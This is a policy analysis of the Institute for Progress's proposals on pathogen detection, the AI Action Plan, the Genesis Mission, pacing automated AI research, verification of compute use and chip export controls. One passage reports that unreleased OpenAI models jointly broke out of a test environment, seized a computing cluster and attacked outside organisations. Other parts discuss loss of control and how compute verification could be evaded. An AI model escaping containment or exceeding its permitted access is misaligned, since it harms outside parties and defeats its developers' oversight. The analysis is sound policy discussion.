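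None of this seems to need a new law. CDC's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees* for 2027 lists permanent powers under the Public Health Service Act, including section 301 on research and sections 361 to 369 on quarantine and communicable disease. CDC does need money from Congress each year.

Grimm says early detection could prevent hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $100 million system would pay for itself if it prevented $200 billion in damage once in 2,000 years. This assumes that officials act on the warning and have an effective way to respond. IFP admits in its foreword that biological defences may take too long to deploy against the worst pandemics.

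CDC has moved toward Grimm's proposal. It began building a system called Biothreat Radar in 2025, and asked for another $45 million for it in 2027, partly for metagenomic sequencing at ports of entry. But the White House had announced Biothreat Radar before IFP published the proposal, and Grimm was trying to make metagenomics central to an existing plan. He made a similar case outside IFP in rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*.

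The Center for Health Security (2026) reports that federal funding for genomic surveillance fell from about $360 million a year to $155 million in 2026, and that the administration requested only $70 million for 2027. Even if Biothreat Radar grows as Grimm hoped, the country's overall ability to track diseases could shrink.

Grimm's research group, now called SecureBio Detection, has meanwhile built part of the system without waiting for CDC. The group and its partners have published 1.3 trillion sequencing reads from municipal wastewater (SecureBio Detection, 2026). They once detected a single measles case in an area of more than a million people. Their fastest warning to a local health agency came seven days after sampling, and they think three days is possible with a lot more money. AI models now handle the clear-cut flagged sequences, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%.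 The results are encouraging, but measles is a known virus, so detecting it doesn't test whether the system can recognise a new one. The group also doesn't know how many measles cases it missed.

### What IFP asked the White House for

In March 2025 IFP answered the White House's request for ideas with 12 recommendations for its AI Action Plan. The first was to create Special Compute Zones, areas where companies could quickly build AI data centres of at least 5 gigawatts, the output of several nuclear reactors. The government would choose places with few obstacles, such as federal land and retired coal plants. It would use emergency and national security provisions in environmental law to speed up permits, and the Defense Production Act to give these projects priority for scarce gas turbines and transformers.

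In return, companies would have to protect their models against foreign governments' hackers. IFP reasons that AI companies are racing each other, so one that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't may fall behind. Making security a condition of getting a fast permit would give companies a business reason to spend on it.

The White House published its plan in July, and the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) partly matches IFP's proposals. The plan offered federal land for data centres and their power plants, and exemptions from some environmental reviews. It did not create special zones or make permits conditional on protection against hackers, but it barred foreign adversaries' technology from the infrastructure and promised separate security standards for military and intelligence data centres. Congress later sped up environmental reviews through BAAJA, which covers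 far more than AI.

IFP also wanted a "grand challenge" to understand how AI models work internally, possibly run through defence agencies and on the scale of the Human Genome Project. The plan included a programme on the same subject led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but without the prizes and purchase commitments IFP had suggested. The plan also largely matched IFP's request to give the government's AI testing body (now CAISI) a national security mission.

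On immigration, IFP got nearly the opposite of what it asked for. It had recommended making visas and green cards easier for AI researchers to get, but the plan's workforce measures were about training Americans. By autumn 2026, IFP was fighting the proposed $100,000 visa fees.

The matches are weak evidence of influence because the administration had its own reasons for most of them. It was loosening environmental rules before the plan came out. The White House left out the most distinctive part of IFP's first recommendation, the exchange of permits for security. The DARPA programme is a closer match, but DARPA is an obvious place for such research. Testimony from Dean Ball, whom 80,000 Hours describes as the plan's main staff writer, would be better evidence than the plan's text.

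### Narrowing the Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The department chose 26 challenges, from fusion power to predicting water supplies, and planned a shared platform of data, models, computers and automated laboratories.

IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from July 2026, advises the Department of Energy to choose a handful of priorities for the mission and give each a measurable target. The executive order that created the mission compares it to the Manhattan Project, which IFP notes had one goal. One of the mission's challenges already has a measurable target, which is to develop nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. IFP also wants the department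 to decide whether the challenges or the platform comes first, and to concentrate on work that suits government, such as basic science, classified research and the electrical grid.

The administration had requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office to support the mission, but a House subcommittee had left the money out. IFP thought clearer goals would help persuade Congress.

Part of the sprawl, however, came from the order itself. AIP reported that it required at least 20 challenges, so the department could set priorities among them but could not start with a short list. Breadth can also help win political support, and IFP's own *Preparing for Launch* had recommended blending several goals to build a broad coalition. The department has 17 national laboratories, and IFP concedes that members of Congress may oppose a mission that does nothing for their state. To address this, IFP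 proposes continuing existing projects and letting every laboratory compete for the new priorities, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Can officials pick the right technologies?

All of this assumes that officials can tell protective technologies from dangerous ones before anyone has built them, which they often can't. A program that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, and an attacker could test a new virus against a public detection system. IFP itself supplies some of the evidence for this objection. Google's work on search led to the design behind today's language models, and the chips that run them descend from video-game hardware, though hardly anyone planned either result.

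IFP replies that the government should act despite the uncertainty. It wants the government to track what AI can do in each field and, at the first sign of a dangerous capability, prepare before it becomes widely available. For example, if a model showed new skill with biological weapons, the government could start stockpiling protective equipment. IFP also warns against acting too early. In 2025 it thought that mathematically proving the security of all critical software would be extremely expensive, but that better coding models might suddenly make it affordable. It therefore suggested fixing slow government purchasing first.

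This is a good answer to uncertainty about timing, but it helps less with predicting which side a technology will favor. An official can measure a model's skill at biology and still not know whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. Judging what the market will neglect is also difficult. The 2025 collection included a proposal for self-driving materials laboratories. Less than a year later, IFP told the Energy Department that start-ups had raised significant capital for such laboratories and that the department should let industry lead where industry was ahead.

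Mistakes do much more harm in some projects than in others. If a pathogen detection system turns out to be useless, the government has mostly wasted money. But the owners of a 5-gigawatt data centre can use it to train almost any kind of model, including more dangerous ones. Requiring good security protects those models from theft but does not affect what the owners choose to build.

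## How IFP weighs slowing AI against speeding it up

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning ways to limit how fast AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

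Some signatories were very senior, but they made up a small share of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (TheZvi, 2026) cites a count of early signatures that, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, equalled 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

IFP responded nine days later with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined three claims from the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. The letter gave no specific justification for these claims, so the IFP team looked for evidence on its own.

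### What IFP made of the three claims

Fist and colleagues think the claim about automation has some empirical support. Full automation would mean AI systems running the whole research process, which takes both software engineering and "research taste", a sense of which experiments are worth trying. In engineering, the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has doubled about every seven months.

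The evidence on taste is thinner. In one Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. Two people is a tiny sample, and IFP's other evidence on taste also comes from Anthropic, whose staff provided a little under half of the letter's early signatures.

The dates are uncertain too. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have talked about full automation by 2028, while in a simple model from the research organisation METR, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Automation also doesn't necessarily make AI improve faster. Anthropic's benchmarks showed a steeper trend with its Mythos models, but benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August.

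Published assessments have since moved closer to the signatories' view. The Institute for Progress removed the word "some" from its online text, which now says that the claim "has empirical support". In September, Leicht and Singer wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that researchers increasingly find their models helping them build better ones, faster and faster. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described full automation as not yet possible but perhaps near.

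The claim about risk rests more on argument than on data. Automation could make dangers arrive sooner, leaving less time to build defences, and it could remove the people who would notice a problem. IFP worries about fields such as biology, where AI may help attackers sooner than defenders. It also worries that companies will lose control of their models, or that one company will keep to itself models far stronger than any available to outsiders. It considers these risks plausible but hard to evaluate.

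IFP's revised text has stronger evidence on loss of control. In July, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including the AI firm Hugging Face. If models like these were building their successors, they could undermine the next generation's safeguards.

IFP's view of pacing AI depends on what people mean by "pacing." A slowdown could delay new medicines and economic growth. But if the risks became real and nobody had prepared, politicians under pressure might respond with much cruder measures.

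### Pacing with conditions attached

IFP therefore proposes its own version, in which the government and the companies would first decide which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. IFP gives examples of possible thresholds without endorsing any of them: a certain rate of improvement in a model's reasoning, an AI-designed method of breaking a widely used form of encryption, or a certain amount of harm from models acting against their developers' intentions.

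If a company's work crossed a threshold, the next step would be to consider moving people and computing power out of that research. Some would go to making models safer or society more resilient. The rest would go to spreading AI's benefits, by serving more customers or building applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for research and 40% for customers. After crossing a threshold, it might move a third of the research chips, half of them to safety work and half to customers. That would leave 40% of its chips for the remaining research, 10% for safety and 50% for customers. The main difference from a pause or a ban on data centres is that the company would use as many chips as before. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under such a scheme than it does today.

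IFP says the government should "incentivize" the move but doesn't say what the incentive should be. Part of the effect may also be only a delay, because serving more customers brings in money that the company can later spend on the research it gave up.

### Measures nobody should regret

Nobody knows whether pacing will be necessary, so IFP wants to begin with "low-regret" measures, which would be worth having even if the danger never came. It sets five criteria for these measures, which the table applies to two of IFP's recommendations: a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing and understanding advanced AI, and a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to develop verification technology.

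| Criterion | CAISI budget | Verification consortium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets only activities that could cause serious, irreversible harm | Partly, since CAISI would advise on AI across the government | Yes, if members agree to check only a few dangerous activities |
| Slows the use of existing AI as little as possible | Yes, since testing alone blocks nothing | Yes, if checking adds little cost |
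| Cheap or useful even if the risks prove small | Yes, since the expertise also helps with cyber and biological threats | Mostly, since companies could also use it to prove they keep other safety promises |
| Does not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage | Neutral | Yes, since it exposes cheating by less cautious ones |
| Does not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse | Doubtful | Depends on who can demand a check |

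The doubt about CAISI concerns the powers IFP wants it to have along with the money. The $84 million would support 184 staff, some of whom would work inside AI companies. CAISI would also pay companies for safety work, inform export controls and have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. An agency that inspects companies, pays them and influences where they can sell might grow too friendly with them or punish one that the president dislikes.

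Verification matters because neither companies nor countries will hold back for long if they suspect the others are cheating. IFP warns that without better technology, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", since inspectors can tell whether a data centre is switched off more easily than what it is doing. It describes four approaches:

- Meters record a data centre's power use. Training a model tends to draw more power, in large coordinated peaks, than running a finished one.
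- Secure hardware inside a chip reports facts about the code it runs without revealing the code.
- An automatic system re-runs a random sample of the other side's computations to see whether the results match what it declared.
- A trusted AI system inspects secret files, reports only whether the other side broke the agreement, and then wipes its memory.

Random checks can be effective even when they are rare. If inspectors re-run a random fraction p of all computing jobs, and n of the jobs break the rules, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Checking 1% of jobs would give inspectors about a 95% chance of catching a cheat who runs 300 forbidden jobs. That assumes the cheat cannot hide jobs or whole data centres, which is why IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared computing power.

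None of this is ready. IFP counts barely 50 people working on it worldwide, and a cheater might be able to disguise training as ordinary use. IFP's remedy is a contest in which teams get small computing clusters, sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for catching another team that breaks them.

Conditional pacing relies on moving resources from dangerous research to safety research, but IFP concedes that it may be impossible in principle to verify that a company trains models only to make them safer. Inspectors would therefore find it easier to confirm that chips had gone to customers than to safety work.

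The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas.

| Area | Number | What IFP wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 2 | Companies share data on how much AI research AI does; a law requires risk plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| Government capacity | 3 | CAISI's budget, clearer roles for agencies, better intelligence on Chinese AI |
| Risk guidelines | 1 | CAISI drafts the thresholds and plans for moving resources |
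| Verification | 6 | The consortium, shared test hardware, prizes, a pilot data centre, federal research, monitoring of foreign computing |
| Resilience | 2 | Defences against cyber and biological attacks, including projects from *The Launch Sequence* |
| The US lead | 7 | Tighter chip controls, protection against copying and theft, more electricity and data centres |
| Diplomacy | 2 | Talks with China and cooperation among national AI institutes |

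None of these would limit what a US company may research today. The largest group is meant to keep the United States further ahead of China.

### Why the plan includes more chips and power

IFP thinks a country with a long lead can use some of that lead to be more cautious. If Chinese companies are eight months behind, as IFP estimates, a US pause of a year would put them in front. If they were two years behind, US companies could shift computing power to safety work and stay ahead, and Washington would have more to bargain with.

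The US lead depends largely on chips. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cited IFP's estimate that US production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for China's Huawei. Yet IFP estimates that the US has only about ten times as much computing power available as China. It blames the smaller gap on approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, smuggling, foreign factories that may be making chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud services that let Chinese developers rent US chips abroad.

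IFP thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the advantage well above a hundred to one and add several months to the lead. It also wants to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. By a US industry estimate, that would add another seven months. IFP says the lead could exceed two years in the best case.

These figures are roughly consistent. If the computing power available to both sides grows at a steady rate, each tenfold advantage in computing power adds about the same amount of time to the lead. A ten-to-one advantage corresponds to a lead of eight months today, so a hundred-to-one advantage would give about sixteen. Stopping distillation would add seven more, for a total of about 23.

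In October the Institute for Progress published *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, which argues that the government could double the lead by the end of 2027 with powers it already has. Based on the August estimate, the lead would grow from eight months to sixteen. The August report had already pointed out that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, can tighten the rules on chipmaking equipment without a new law. In November the bureau closed the cloud loophole and tightened Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories, which Rhodium Group calls the biggest such move of Trump's second term.

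Chip controls alone would probably not double the lead that soon. Rhodium Group estimates that firm enforcement would widen the gap in computing power from 6x to 12x in 2027. By the same rough logic, that would stretch an eight-month lead to about eleven months. Much of the rest would have to come from stopping distillation, but the evidence on how much distillation helps Chinese developers is disputed. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models trail by a steady interval because their makers keep copying American ones. But a steady gap in computing power would produce the same pattern. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* concludes that distillation does not fully explain China's progress.

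Electricity is the other constraint. IFP cites a projection that data centres will use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5% in 2024, while China generates more than twice as much power as the United States. IFP wants faster grid connections and permits, some of which BAAJA has since provided. It also revives its 2025 proposal for special data-centre zones, but now only in communities that volunteer. Developers would have to pay for their own power supply and sign enforceable agreements with those communities, covering things like tax revenue and school funding.

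### The safety-focused case against IFP

Safety-focused critics can argue the thresholds would come too late. In IFP's worst case, models make large leaps every week or even day. Officials would have to confirm that a company had crossed a threshold, agree on a response and get the company to move its chips, all before the next leap. The July break-out from OpenAI might already count under one of IFP's sample thresholds, depending on how much harm that threshold requires. IFP nevertheless says the automation of AI research does not yet justify moving resources.

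IFP wants CAISI to plan the response now and to build defences that would help society cope with more capable models. Planning ahead helps only if CAISI sets the thresholds well below the point of danger. IFP suggests no numbers, so readers can't tell whether the thresholds would be low enough.

The same critics can say that seeking a lead intensifies the race. Beijing dismissed September's calls for pacing as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy, and tighter chip controls would look like such containment. IFP answers that the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's compliance with nuclear agreements while competing in everything else. It also sees dependence on American chips as leverage, as Fist argued in 2025 congressional testimony about the Chinese company DeepSeek. But to use that leverage, Washington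 would have to offer to relax the controls, and relaxing them would shorten the lead that was supposed to provide more time.

A lead over China also does not by itself slow the race among American companies. Leicht warns that if even one major developer refuses to join a pacing agreement, almost as much risk remains. IFP thinks the threat of legal action could hold US companies to one without new technology. The government would have to be willing to take that action, but in September President Trump indicated that he was not interested in pacing.

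### The pro-growth case against IFP

Pro-growth critics can say that a government with the power to slow AI will use it. Thresholds, data centres that report their activity and inspectors inside companies would supply much of what a licensing system needs. IFP might want these tools for rare emergencies, but a later administration could lower the thresholds. Adam Thierer, who favours light regulation, complained of "very arbitrary ad hoc governance" in R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI*. He was not talking about IFP, but people who share his view have little reason to trust that government with the power to slow AI.

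IFP replies that an unprepared government may do something worse. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how government action in June took two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days. IFP also points to proposals in Congress to ban new data centres, and to New York's pause on permits for the largest ones.

The June shutdown supports IFP's warning, because officials used a blunt measure when they had no precise one. The proposed bans are weaker evidence. IFP itself responds to local opposition by proposing money for host communities and protection for electricity customers, which suggests that many opponents care little about automated research and that thresholds and chip meters would not win them over.

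IFP and the pro-growth camp disagree more sharply about chip controls. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued that the controls waste a chance to keep China dependent on American chips and push it to make its own. IFP answers that chips are scarce, so each one sold to China is unavailable to an American organisation. That argument holds while the shortage lasts, but it does not settle whether controls help Chinese chipmakers in the long run.

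### When the issue is already loud

IFP developed its method for issues that get moderate attention, and AI now gets far more than that. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists four rival statements that came from the industry in five days of July, including the pacing letter. In November the Democrats swept the midterm elections amid a growing backlash against data centres.

IFP has responded by breaking a contentious question into routine policy measures. Congress can fund CAISI through an ordinary spending bill. IFP expects Congress to attach the MATCH Act, which would restrict more chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill. Agencies can run prize competitions under a 2010 law, and the National Science Foundation could pay for verification research from its existing X-Labs money. These measures also appeal to different people. The America First Policy Institute, which is close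 to Trump, has recommended $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISI, a range that includes IFP's figure.

IFP has also sought some publicity. The team published a shorter version of the report, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, on Noahpinion, the blog where Stapp later made his appeal for BAAJA. Publicity may even have helped with chips, since the November rule came amid leaks about a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

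The dull parts can probably still pass quietly, but conditional pacing would draw public attention. If officials pressed some of the country's most valuable companies to move staff and chips out of their main research, it would immediately be national news, and the president would have to take a side. According to IFP's own theory, a president taking a side makes bipartisan support much harder to get.
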